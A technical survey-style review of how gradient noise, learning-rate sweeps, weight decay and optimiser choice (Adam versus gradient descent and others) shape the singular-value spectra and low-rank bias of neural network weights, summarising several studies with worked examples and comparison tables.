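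Unlike the rank measures, this gap depends on scale, so doubling a matrix doubles the gap. The sweep therefore shows that the largest singular values moved further from the middle ones in absolute terms, but the rank may not have changed.

The cause is also uncertain. Raising the learning rate η strengthens the noise but also lengthens every step along the gradient, which by itself can produce a larger outlier. Varying the batch size B at a fixed η would have isolated the effect of noise better.

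### Noise that shrinks with the weights

Gradient noise in one layer passes through the other layers, so unlike isotropic noise, it is stronger in some directions than in others. Researchers often study this with label noise, a fresh random error added to the training targets at every step.

Consider a linear network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Its layers are two vectors u and v of length two, and its prediction is their inner product u·v times the input. For an input of 1 and a prediction error r, which includes the label noise, one step of SGD gives

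u ← u + ηrv, v ← v + ηru.

Each step changes the weight vectors u and v of the two layers in proportion to each other, so small weights receive little noise. Each step multiplies the area of the parallelogram spanned by u and v by exactly 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r is the error. With η = 0.1 and errors of ±1, the area shrinks by 1% per step and falls a hundredfold in about 460 steps. Because the gradient keeps u·v close to its target as the area shrinks, u and v become parallel, and the 2 × 2 matrix with columns u and v approaches rank one.

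Under gradient flow, the area stays constant because the factor η²r² vanishes as the step size goes to zero. With a finite step size but no label noise, r goes to zero as the network fits the data, so the area stops shrinking.

In *SGD vs GD* (2024), Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion proved a general version for two-layer linear networks with squared loss. They stacked the weights of both layers into one matrix Θ and tracked the determinant of ΘᵀΘ, which is the product of Θ's squared singular values. Gradient flow preserves this determinant, but in a continuous model of SGD with label noise it decays exponentially from any starting point, at a rate proportional to the learning rate η and to the noise variance.

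This result is weaker than a proof of low rank, because a determinant can go to zero when only one singular value does and all the others stay large. The theorem is also trivial if the hidden layer has fewer units than the inputs and outputs combined, since the determinant is then zero from the start.

Varre and colleagues derived an equation for the individual singular values of the first layer in a network with one output. It contains a repulsion that pushes the larger of two singular values up and the smaller one down, and random kicks that scale with the weights. Such kicks tend to shrink a number. For example, a number that alternately grows and shrinks by 10% loses 1% every two steps. Experiments showed similar behaviour beyond linear networks and regression.

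*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies wide networks whose starting weights are so large that training would normally barely move the first layer. Label noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, and these oscillations steadily shrink the first layer. Once the first layer is small enough, its rows turn towards the target direction, and if they all align with it, the layer's weight matrix has rank one.

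In their theorem, which assumes a very small η, the number of steps before the first layer leaves its starting region is proportional to 1/η². The factor 1 − η²r² in the example above gives the same scaling. Halving the learning rate quadruples this number of steps, but only doubles the number needed to learn a mode under gradient flow. A run with a small learning rate can therefore fit its data long before the noise has a noticeable effect.

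Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1 without weight decay, changing 5–20% of the labels at random at each step. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5%, and the networks kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed individual weights. That is evidence of sparsity but not necessarily of low rank, since a sparse matrix can have full rank.

### Large learning rates keep the noise going

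*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) showed that for squared loss, an SGD step on one example equals a full-batch step with random errors added to the labels. The variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss. So even when the labels are clean, as in most training, mini-batch noise acts like label noise that fades as the network fits the data.

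A large learning rate can keep gradient noise from fading. SGD then bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the training loss settles on a plateau instead of falling to zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed that noise on this plateau simplifies the network, and that the network fits the remaining details after the learning rate drops.

They first tested this on a diagonal linear network, which predicts Σ u_i v_i x_i. Its two layers are diagonal matrices, so the singular values of their product are the numbers |u_i v_i|. They trained it on 80 examples with 200 inputs each, only 20 of which affected the target. The longer they kept the learning rate large, the fewer products remained nonzero and the lower the test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution, so the plateau alone was not enough.

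For ordinary networks, they measured features, not weights. They trained DenseNet-100, a deep convolutional network, on three image sets with batches of 256 and no weight decay. Near the output, an average of 50–60% of units were typically active and distinct from one another with small learning rates, compared with 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the test error was 60% with small learning rates and 35% with larger ones. They note that sparser features may not have caused the better accuracy.

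In smaller networks, the rank of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every prediction with respect to every weight) fell during the plateau. In a ReLU network fitted to 12 points, the rank fell because units stopped responding to inputs, although the weights did not go to zero. The Jacobian can therefore have low rank even when the weight matrices have full rank.

### When the data fix the rank

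Noise cannot remove a direction needed to fit the data. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer linear network with residual connections to reproduce its input, using noisy labels. Each layer computes I + W, where I is the identity matrix, and any two layers that are inverses of each other solve the task. The layers have full rank in all of these solutions, but their singular values differ from one solution to another.

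One way to predict which solution SGD favours is to approximate the effect of its finite, noisy steps as a penalty added to the loss. Among perfect solutions, the penalty is η/(4B) times the average squared gradient of one example, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. For a direction with label-noise variance q and first-layer singular value s, the penalty is proportional to s² + q/s². This is smallest at s = q^(1/4), so a direction with 16 times the noise variance gets a singular value twice as large. If the noise is equal in all directions, the singular values are all equal.

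The ratio η/B multiplies the whole penalty, so it does not change which of these solutions it is lowest for. The ratio matters only when something else, such as weight decay, competes with the penalty. In experiments with 16 × 16 matrices, 16 random starts and two million steps, Arditi and colleagues found layers close to these predictions. When they wrote each W as a product of two matrices, the weights instead collapsed to zero without any weight decay, leaving only the residual connections.

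Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, returned to the setting of the mode equation, with its balanced and aligned layers, and added the noise that SGD would produce in each mode. The variance of this noise per unit of time is

(η/B) L² [2(σ* − σ)² + q] σ^(4−4/L),

where q is the variance of the label noise. Without label noise, the variance is zero for a mode that has not started to grow and zero again for one that has reached its target. With two layers, it peaks when the mode is halfway there.

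The experiments used 12 × 12 matrices and target singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.4, with B = 1 and η = 0.005. SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but more slowly. Without label noise, each mode ends at the same value as under gradient flow. The timing is hard to predict from the theory, since a simulation of the continuous equation learned all the modes in about 30 units of time, while SGD took about 200.

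With label noise, the singular values keep fluctuating around their targets. For two layers with q = 0.1 and η/B = 0.005, the theory gives standard deviations of 0.022 for the mode with target 1 and 0.014 for the mode with target 0.4. Fluctuations this small barely affect any measure of rank.

### Which assumptions separate the results

| Source | Noise | Setting | Effect on the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
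| Aarts and colleagues | Steady noise around the solution | Target known, some modes equal | Equal singular values separate |
| *From SGD to Spectra* | Isotropic | Any single matrix | Small singular values grow |
| Varre and colleagues | Label noise, scaled by the weights | Hidden layer wider than needed | Stacked weights lose rank |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Mini-batch noise, kept up by a high loss | Many solutions fit the data | Sparser features, lower Jacobian rank |
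| Arditi and colleagues | Label noise, scaled by the weights | Full-rank target | Layers stay full rank, spectrum follows the noise |
| Corlouer and colleagues | Mini-batch noise, fading with the error | Target fully known, modes aligned | Timing changes, final values do not |

Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, raises small singular values, while noise that is multiplied by the weights leaves a zero singular value at zero. This second kind can lower the rank, but only if the network has directions that the data do not need and the noise lasts long enough to remove them. Corlouer and colleagues excluded most of these directions by assuming that the modes were aligned, so their result does not contradict that of Varre and colleagues. With weight decay, isotropic noise can return a network to a higher rank, but the SGD noise that Wang and Jacot analysed cannot.

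Real mini-batch noise is closer to the second kind. When Corlouer and colleagues trained without label noise, SGD brought the strongest mode almost exactly to its target in every run. Simulated isotropic noise scattered it widely. Simulated noise that depended on the weights scattered it less, and this scatter shrank with finer time steps.

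## What do learning-rate sweeps on ordinary networks and language models show?

In most learning-rate sweeps, researchers train copies of the same network at several learning rates for the same number of epochs, then compare the final weights. The singular values usually fall off more steeply at larger learning rates, but the learning rate also changes how far each network has trained, how strongly weight decay acts and how large the weights become, and few sweeps separate these effects.

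### Sweeps on small networks

Hou and colleagues found no clear link between η and spectral decay in their matrix-completion test, but they did find one in their network experiments. These experiments mainly tested their own design, which places a diagonal layer between two fully connected layers and limits the Frobenius norm of each fully connected layer to 1. They compared it with an ordinary two-layer network. Neither network had a nonlinear activation in the main experiments.

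The optimisers were Adam, NAdam (Adam with a different form of momentum) and mini-batch SGD with and without momentum. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve in every run. For two regression tasks, predicting house prices and the length of New York taxi trips, the starting rates ranged from 0.0001 to 3. For handwritten digits, the small network replaced the last layer of a large pretrained image model, and the starting rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 1 for the two Adam variants and from 0.001 to 5 for SGD. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each optimiser ran at only two starting rates.

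Very large learning rates could make the loss oscillate and still produce a fast-decaying spectrum. Small ones could leave a flatter spectrum at a similar test loss. For example, Hou and colleagues found that Adam at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 gave nearly equal test losses but different spectra. The two networks also lost different amounts of accuracy after pruning, which removed the first layer's small singular values and one hidden unit for each value removed.

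The description "nearly equal" fits the taxi task, where the constrained network had a test loss of 5.248 × 10⁻⁶ at both rates, but not house prices, where its loss was 77% higher at the smaller rate. Very large rates did worse still. With Adam at η = 3, the loss on house prices was about 80 times the best one, so a steep spectrum at that rate comes from a network that fits badly.

All runs on a task lasted equally long, and Adam changes each weight by at most roughly η per step. Weights trained at 0.0001 could therefore move only about a tenth as far from their random starting values as weights trained at 0.001. The flatter spectrum at the smaller rate may be left over from the initialisation.

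The regression networks also have one output and no nonlinearity, so the product of their layers is one row, which has rank one at every learning rate. A single hidden unit could replace the taxi network's ten without changing any prediction. The learning rate therefore altered the spectrum of the first layer but not the rank of the product. The pruning results depend on the first layer because the method truncates its spectrum without checking which directions the next layer uses.

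Full-batch training on the two regression tasks converged more slowly but gave a similar pattern of spectral decay, so gradient noise cannot be the main cause of that pattern.

### Longer training can raise or lower the rank

A larger learning rate gave a higher effective rank after the same number of steps in the two-layer linear example, but a steeper spectrum in the network sweeps of Hou and colleagues. The starting weights can explain the difference. The linear model starts near zero and gains modes, whereas an ordinary layer starts with a high rank and loses rank as a few singular values grow large.

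*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* shows this second pattern in several architectures, where the largest singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank fell during training. A sweep at equal epochs can therefore show rank rising or falling with η even if η only speeds up training.

Comparing networks at equal training loss is fairer, but lowering the rank can also raise the loss. Andriianov and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter language model with a penalty on the singular values. At the end of training, a penalty strength of 0.7 had reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. A learning-rate sweep that reports only the rank would not show such an increase in loss.

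### Spectra during language-model pretraining

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, tracked how fast the spectrum changes while a language model trains. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied label noise.) They divide the singular values of a matrix by their sum, which gives the same numbers p_i as in the effective rank. Their stability measure is the distance between these lists at two consecutive steps:

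√(Σ (p_i(t+1) − p_i(t))²).

If the p_i stay fixed, so do all three rank measures.

Two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and two LLaMA models, with 0.5 and 2 billion, each went through two phases when trained with AdamW. In the smaller GPT-2, the measured change in the spectrum peaked at about 0.01 per step within the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to about 4. This change then dropped to about 0.0001 per step, after which the loss improved slowly. The weights kept changing for much longer than the spectrum did.

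Lowering the learning rate made the spectrum change even more slowly. In one run of 20,400 steps, Zhang and colleagues cut η tenfold at step 10,200 and again at step 15,300. Each time, the measure fell sharply and the validation loss began to fall again. In another run, the measure stayed roughly constant while η was constant, then shrank along with η once a linear decay began at step 3,650. With a cosine schedule, the measure declined more gradually.

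A short argument explains why. For gradient descent, one step changes W by −ηG, where G is the gradient. The list of singular values then moves by at most η‖G‖, and its sum by at most √d times as much for a d × d matrix. Dividing by the sum gives a bound on the stability measure of

(1 + √d) η‖G‖ / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...).

The bound falls if η falls or if the weights grow. It limits how fast the spectrum can change but not where it ends up. The experiments don't show how η affects the final spectrum either, because they changed η within a run instead of comparing runs at different rates.

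Zhang and colleagues also argue that the stable spectrum acts as a bottleneck for the loss. Their theorem covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained by full-batch gradient descent. It assumes that the weights grow at every step and that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value stays bounded, which rules out a collapse to low rank. In the proof, growing weights shrink the gradients, which slows the decrease in the loss, and they also slow changes in the spectrum. This establishes a common cause for the two effects, but not that one produces the other. The 0.5-billion-parameter model also had a more variable spectrum with weight decay than without it, yet reached a lower final loss. Zhang and colleagues accept that a smaller value of their measure does not mean a better model.

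Changes of 0.0001 per step can also add up. For a random 768 × 768 matrix, the vector of p_i has a Euclidean length of only about 0.04, so each step would change it by about 0.25%. A few hundred of these changes in the same direction would change the spectrum completely. To rule out this drift, Zhang and colleagues compared the spectrum at each step with the final one by cosine similarity, which came close to 1 early in training.

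However, cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest singular values. The matrix from the earlier table has ten singular values of 1 and ninety of 0.005. If the ninety rise to 0.05, the effective rank rises from 13 to 37, but the cosine similarity between the two spectra is 0.99. The effective rank can therefore keep changing after an early plateau in cosine similarity.

### Why η alone can be the wrong variable

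The weights appear in the bound above because a step of fixed length changes a large matrix proportionally less than a small one. Normalisation layers strengthen this effect. They rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, so in the simplest case multiplying W by a constant doesn't change the network's predictions. The loss then depends only on the direction of W, as do all three rank measures.

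Suppose the gradient has norm G when ‖W‖ = 1. Doubling all the weights leaves the loss unchanged but halves the gradient, because the same relative change in W now takes twice the absolute change. A gradient descent step therefore turns W by an angle of about ηG/‖W‖², and η/‖W‖² is called the effective learning rate. For Adam, whose step length barely depends on the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is η/‖W‖. If the weight norm doubles, gradient descent needs four times the learning rate to turn W as fast as before, and Adam needs twice the rate.

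Weight decay then ties η to λ. In the scale-free case the gradient is perpendicular to W, so each step adds η²G²/‖W‖² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 4ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

‖W‖² = (G/2)√(η/λ), which gives an effective rate of η/‖W‖² = 2√(ηλ)/G.

Once the norm has settled, quadrupling either η or λ only doubles the effective learning rate, so a sweep over λ is partly a sweep over that rate. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing, and after t steps the effective rate approaches 1/(G√(2t)) regardless of η. Both results treat G as constant, which real training does not guarantee. The ResNet-18 in the sweeps had normalisation layers, so weight decay may have affected its rank partly through the effective rate.

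Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the idea on models that are not exactly scale-free. They trained a 124-million-parameter Llama model with AdamW under four very different learning-rate schedules, rescaling the weights at every step so that η/‖W‖ followed the same path in each run. The loss curves differed by about 0.002 on average, while changing only the random seed shifted them by more than 0.01. In 26 such comparisons across several architectures, data sets and optimisers, the average difference stayed below 0.005.

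The same rule held when they left the weight norm alone. At the usual learning rates, a run without weight decay (λ = 0) had different losses from a run with λ = 0.1. When they adjusted the first run's learning rate so that its effective rate matched the second's, the losses agreed to within 0.005 on average. Most of the effect of weight decay on the loss therefore came through the effective learning rate.

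The reason for the close agreement is unclear. Fixing the adjustable gains in the normalisation layers makes a transformer closer to scale-free, but it made the match worse. Liu and colleagues compared only losses, not spectra, and they caution that runs with matching losses may have different weights. These experiments therefore don't establish whether equal effective rates also produce equal spectra, though in the idealised scale-free case the directions of W would follow the same path.

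### Schedules, width and the choice of measure

A single value of η also leaves out the schedule. Under AdamW, the fraction of the starting weights that remains after training is about exp(−λ Σ η_t), summed over all steps. In the 0.5-billion-parameter LLaMA run, η rose to 0.0006 and then fell to a tenth of that over 100,000 steps, with λ = 0.1, so about 4% of the starting weights would remain. Halving the learning rate over the same number of steps would leave 19%. A sweep over η at fixed λ therefore also changes how much of the random initialisation remains in the final spectrum.

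The timing of the high-rate phase also matters. In *Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 130. They argue that rank changes little after the cuts because the updates are small. To save computation, they trained with matrices of half the full rank and allowed full rank for only 50 epochs. When those epochs came first, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in the first layer ended at 59. When they came just before the first cut, it ended at 38, and accuracy was 91.87% instead of 91.26%. One very small singular value can make this ratio very large even when the matrix is far from low rank.

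The same η can also be mild for one network and extreme for another. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks of width n with the usual initialisation and one learning rate for all layers. As the network widens, the largest stable rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n with squared error, but only to 1/√n with cross-entropy, because the outputs can then grow very large without destabilising the gradients. Going from 256 to 1,024 units thus lowers the limit fourfold with squared error and twofold with cross-entropy. At rates proportional to 1/n, the hidden layers of a very wide network hardly learn, so their spectra should stay close to those of the random initial weights. Sweeps on networks of different widths are easier to compare if each rate is expressed as a fraction of the largest stable one.

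A larger learning rate often also changes the weight norm, which confounds any sweep that uses a scale-dependent measure, such as the vision-transformer sweep in *From SGD to Spectra*.

Other sweeps measure compressibility without recording weight spectra. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons in trained networks and measured how much test accuracy they kept. Across several architectures and data sets, networks trained at larger rates kept more. These networks also relied less on misleading cues, such as the colour of a digit when colour predicts the label only in the training data.

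Removing neurons differs from truncating a spectrum. A weight matrix with identical nonzero rows has rank one, even though none of its neurons is zero. A matrix with many zero rows has low rank, so easily removable neurons suggest a steeper spectrum but don't prove it.

*When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (2025) found that larger learning rates made Adam's running record of gradient sizes harder to compress in a small GPT model. This is the opposite of the trend seen in weights, but the record is separate from the weights and is kept only during training, so the two findings do not conflict.

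### The learning-rate studies side by side

The studies differ in so many settings that a count of positive and negative results would mean little. None combines a sweep over η with equal training loss and a scale-free rank measure for each layer. In the table, "not varied" means that the sweep over η kept weight decay fixed.

| Study | Optimiser | Gradient noise | Weight decay | Range of η | Measure | Effect of a larger η |
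|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and colleagues, ResNet-18 | SGD | Mini-batch | 0.0005 | Several rates, including 1.5 | Count of singular values above a cutoff, after scaling | Rank tends to fall |
| Aarts and colleagues, Boltzmann machine | SGD | Mini-batch | Not varied | 0.01 to 0.1 | Gap between modes with equal targets | Gap grows as √(η/B) |
| *From SGD to Spectra*, vision transformer | SGD | Mini-batch | Not varied | 0.001 to 0.1 | Largest minus median singular value | Gap grows, then shrinks |
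| Andriushchenko and colleagues, DenseNet | SGD | Mini-batch | None | Small against large | Active, distinct features | Fewer features |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Mostly SGD | Mini-batch | Not varied | Several rates | Accuracy after removing neurons | More accuracy kept |
| Hou and colleagues, small networks | Adam, NAdam, SGD | Mostly mini-batch | None, but a limit on layer norms | 0.0001 to 3 (regression) | Spectrum of the first layer | Faster decay |
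| Hou and colleagues, matrix completion | Gradient descent | None | None | Around 0.01 | Spectrum of the product | No clear effect |
| Matveev and colleagues | Gradient descent | None | Not varied | Up to divergence | Weight norms and sharpness | Norm usually rises past the critical rate; rank not measured |
| Kothapalli and colleagues | Gradient descent, Adam | None | Not varied | 0.01 to 1 (Adam) | Heaviness of the tail | Heavy tail forms sooner |
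| Zhang and colleagues, language models | AdamW | Mini-batch | 0 to 0.125 | Lowered within each run | Change per step in the scaled spectrum | Faster change; final rank not compared |

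## Does Adam have the same low-rank bias as gradient descent?

Most theorems about low-rank bias concern gradient descent or SGD, but most practitioners train language models with AdamW. Gradient descent learns weak modes late, and Adam removes much of this delay by dividing each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Adam also scales each weight separately, so the result can depend on the coordinate system of the weights even when the loss does not.

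### Weak modes no longer wait

Sabanayagam and Lucey derived versions of the mode equation for several optimisers. They kept its assumptions: a fully observed target, balanced layers, aligned singular directions and no gradient noise. A mode with singular value σ has strength a = σ^(1/L) in each of the L layers, and the gradient pushes a towards its target with strength

g = σ^(1−1/L) |σ* − σ|.

Each optimiser turns this push into a speed for a:

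- Gradient descent moves a at speed g, which gives the original mode equation.
- SignSGD, which replaces every entry of the gradient by its sign, moves a at speed 1.
- Muon without momentum also moves a at speed 1, because it sets every nonzero singular value of the update to 1.
- Adam moves a at speed g/(g + ε), if the current gradient stands in for its running averages. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

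To move a by one unit, signSGD needs 1 unit of time, gradient descent needs 1/g, and Adam needs 1 + ε/g. Adding these up over the growth of a mode gives

t_Adam = t_signSGD + ε t_GD.

The table applies this to the earlier two-layer example, in which every mode starts at σ = 0.001. The last column shows a mode that is absent from the target. The optimisers take steps of different sizes, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

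| Optimiser | Time for σ* = 1 to reach half | Time for σ* = 0.1 to reach half | Time for an absent mode to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.5 | 23 | 500 |
| SignSGD, Muon | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| Adam, ε = 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 50 |

Under signSGD, the weak mode reaches its target first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. The two modes grow at the same rate until the weak one finishes at t = 0.28, which keeps the effective rank of the product at 2. The effective rank then falls to its final value of 1.36 as the strong mode finishes. Under gradient descent, it fell to 1.04 and then rose to the same final value.

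SignSGD and Muon learn weak modes faster than gradient descent, and they also remove unneeded modes faster. They bring the absent mode to exactly zero after 0.03 units of time, while gradient descent never brings it to exactly zero.

With its default ε, Adam behaves like signSGD for almost the whole run. It slows down only when g falls below ε, which happens at σ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an absent mode in a two-layer network. With ε = 0.1, the strong mode again comes first. The order changes at ε ≈ 0.025 in this example, so a constant meant for numerical stability can also set the strength of the low-rank bias. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes g but not ε, so the same ε can be negligible for one loss and large for another.

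Sabanayagam and Lucey give laws of this kind for any depth L ≥ 2, and simulations with four layers matched them. They also cover the optimisers Shampoo, which rescales the gradient using matrices built from past gradients, and K-FAC, which divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature of the loss.

| Optimiser | Growth from near zero | Mode absent from the target | Approach to the target |
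|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The wait grows without limit as σ(0) shrinks | Fades as a power of time | Exponential, faster for large targets |
| SignSGD, Muon | Finite wait | Exactly zero in finite time | Constant speed, then stops |
| Adam | Like gradient descent while g is well below ε, then like signSGD | Like signSGD, then a slow tail | Like signSGD, then exponential |
| Shampoo | Like gradient descent, then a catch-up phase | Fades as a power of time | Exponential, sometimes slower for large targets |
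| K-FAC without damping | Finite wait | Fades exponentially | Exponential, same rate for all targets |

K-FAC usually includes a damping constant, which brings back the long wait for modes below a certain size.

Like the original mode equation, these laws describe how the modes change during training, not where training ends, because the target is fully observed. For Adam and signSGD, they also assume that the layers are diagonal matrices, so each mode corresponds to a single weight in every layer. Trained layers are not diagonal, and their singular directions mix many weights.

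### The choice of coordinates matters to Adam

Suppose a model predicts with the product W = UVᵀ. Multiplying both factors by the same rotation Q leaves W unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. Two runs that start from (U, V) and (UQ, VQ) therefore make the same predictions initially. If the first run has gradient G for U, the second has GQ. Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηG in the first run and ηGQ in the second, so the second run remains a rotated copy of the first and their products always agree.

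Adam squares the entries of the gradient, and squaring does not commute with rotation. For example, if G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and Q is a rotation by 45 degrees, then GQ has rows (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71). Rotating G and then squaring the entries gives two identical rows, (4.5, 0.5). Squaring first and then rotating gives rows (3.54, −2.12) and (3.54, 2.12), which cannot be squares because one entry is negative.

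On the first step, Adam's update is close to η times the sign of each gradient entry. For G, the signs form a matrix of ones, which has rank one. For GQ, they form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), whose two singular values are equal. The rank and spectrum of Adam's update can thus depend on the coordinates in which the same gradient is written, whereas gradient descent's update has singular values in the ratio 3 to 1 in both cases.

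Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, uses this symmetry to test optimisers. An optimiser passes if rotating the starting weights rotates the weights at every later step in the same way. Singh shows that an update rule that uses only the current gradient G passes exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any function that maps one matrix to another. The rotation cancels in GGᵀ, so it does not affect H(GGᵀ).

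Many optimisers take the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a fixed size, but they measure size differently. Such an optimiser passes if multiplying a matrix on the right by a rotation doesn't change its size. Muon measures size by the largest singular value, which is 3 for both G and GQ, so it passes. Adam and signSGD measure size by the largest entry, which changes from 2 to 2.12, so they fail.

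Gradient descent with or without momentum, Shampoo, and a variant of Adam that Singh calls scalar-Adam all pass. Scalar-Adam divides the updates to all weights by one shared number, the root mean square of the recent gradient entries. Singh proved that dividing the whole gradient by a common number, even one that changes over time, changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path. The theorem does not exactly cover scalar-Adam's running average, so Singh checked that case by experiment.

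### Nine optimisers on one recovery problem

To see whether the test predicts low-rank bias, Singh used a matrix-sensing problem similar to that of Gunasekar and colleagues. The unknown matrix was 40 × 40 with rank 3. The data were 462 random linear measurements, twice the 231 numbers needed to specify such a matrix but far fewer than its 1,600 entries. The factors U and V were also 40 × 40, so the learned matrix could have any rank, and their entries started at a scale of 0.001. Training used no gradient noise or weight decay.

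Each of nine optimisers ran until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷ or for 20,000 steps, whichever came first. Muon, signum (signSGD with momentum), Lion (another sign-based method) and RMSProp used a learning rate that decayed over the run, because optimisers with steps of fixed size cannot settle at a solution. Adafactor is a version of Adam that uses less memory. The recovery error is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the learned and true matrices, divided by the norm of the true matrix.

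| Optimiser | Rotation test | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Passes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Passes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Passes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Passes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | Fails | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | Fails | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | Fails | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | Fails | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | Fails | 0.573 | 14.4 |

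The values are averages over three random starts, and the two groups' results did not overlap. Singh chose each learning rate by its recovery error, which nobody could measure in practice. This choice cannot explain Adam's result, however, because Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.03.

The optimisers that pass the test were more sensitive to the learning rate. For gradient descent, the error rose from 0.113 at η = 0.003 to 0.131 at 0.01 and 0.437 at 0.03, and training diverged at 0.1. For scalar-Adam, it rose from 0.165 at η = 0.0003 to 0.357 at 0.01. Large steps can therefore weaken the low-rank bias even without gradient noise, although Hou and colleagues found no clear effect in their matrix-completion sweep. Gradient-flow theory explains only the good results at small rates. Muon did better at large rates, with almost perfect recovery at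 0.03 and 0.1 and errors of 0.75 or more at smaller rates.

Starting closer to zero did not help Adam much either. Reducing the starting scale from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered gradient descent's error from 0.318 to 0.131, but Adam's only from 0.584 to 0.573. The mode equations predict this difference, because a smaller start strengthens the order in which gradient descent learns modes, while a rule that moves all modes at equal speed has no such order.

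### Which part of Adam raises the rank?

Adam differs from gradient descent in several ways, so Singh built a family of optimisers between Adam and scalar-Adam. Each one divides the update for a weight by

(own gradient scale)^p × (shared gradient scale)^(1−p).

This optimizer is Adam at p = 1 and scalar-Adam at p = 0, with momentum and everything else unchanged. As p fell from 1 to 0, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201. It also fell steadily at each of four fixed learning rates, but at a fifth, much larger rate of 0.1, it stayed near 0.6 throughout. Adam's weaker low-rank bias therefore comes mainly from rescaling weights individually, not from adapting the overall step size.

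That individual rescaling is also what makes Adam fast. Scalar-Adam took about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

Another variant used one gradient scale for each row of U and V. This rule passes the rotation test but still rescales rows differently. Its error was 0.461 and its effective rank was 9.0, both between the values for Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh concludes that about 30% of Adam's extra error comes from breaking the symmetry.

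A different experiment casts doubt on that attribution. Singh trained Adam on 12 sensing problems, running each from the original starting weights and from four rotated copies of them. The rotations changed the final matrix by 33% on average, but the recovery error hardly changed (mean difference −0.008, standard deviation 0.017). The starting weights are random and have no preferred direction, so no coordinate system can be better on average. Using one scale for a whole row also stops Adam from enlarging the weak entries within that row, which could explain the improvement without symmetry.

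Reordering the hidden coordinates and flipping their signs moved the starting weights as far as the rotations did but left Adam's final matrix unchanged up to rounding error. Adam is affected only by changes that mix coordinates.

### Where the test fails to predict the rank

Singh repeated the comparison on matrices up to 256 × 256 with ten random starts. Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon still had lower average errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. The other two of the nine optimisers did not stay in their groups.

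Shampoo passes the test, but with its damping constant left untuned it did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes. Signum fails the test, yet it recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed more slowly. On the 40 × 40 problem with a starting rate of 0.003, its error was 0.445 after a 20,000-step schedule, 0.054 after 40,000 steps and essentially zero after 60,000. With a starting rate of 0.001, the error stayed above 0.6. Whether this coordinate-wise optimiser found the low-rank solution therefore depended on the learning rate and its schedule.

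Signum's success was more fragile than gradient descent's. When Singh added a full-rank remainder carrying 1% of the target's squared strength, signum's error rose from 0.025 to 0.290 and gradient descent's rose from 0.112 to 0.214. Signum still did much better than Adam, whose error was 0.555.

Singh also constructed a rule that passes the rotation test but had an error of 0.609, worse than Adam's. The rule divides the gradient of each factor by the squared size of the other factor, separately in each direction, which gives weak directions large steps. The test shows whether an optimiser depends on arbitrary coordinates, but the optimiser's low-rank bias also depends on how quickly it grows small singular values compared with large ones.

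### Smaller steps do not turn Adam into gradient descent

Adam might differ from gradient descent only because its steps are too large. Singh tested this on four hyperspectral images, which record each pixel at 100 or more wavelengths. The task was to fill in missing entries in each image's matrix, which has one row per pixel and one column per wavelength, using factors of rank 48. All comparisons were at equal training loss.

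As the learning rate fell to 10⁻⁶, scalar-Adam's matrix came within 0.06% of gradient descent's, while Adam's remained 5% to 18% away. On one image, cutting the learning rate another tenfold made little difference to the gap in rank between Adam and gradient descent.
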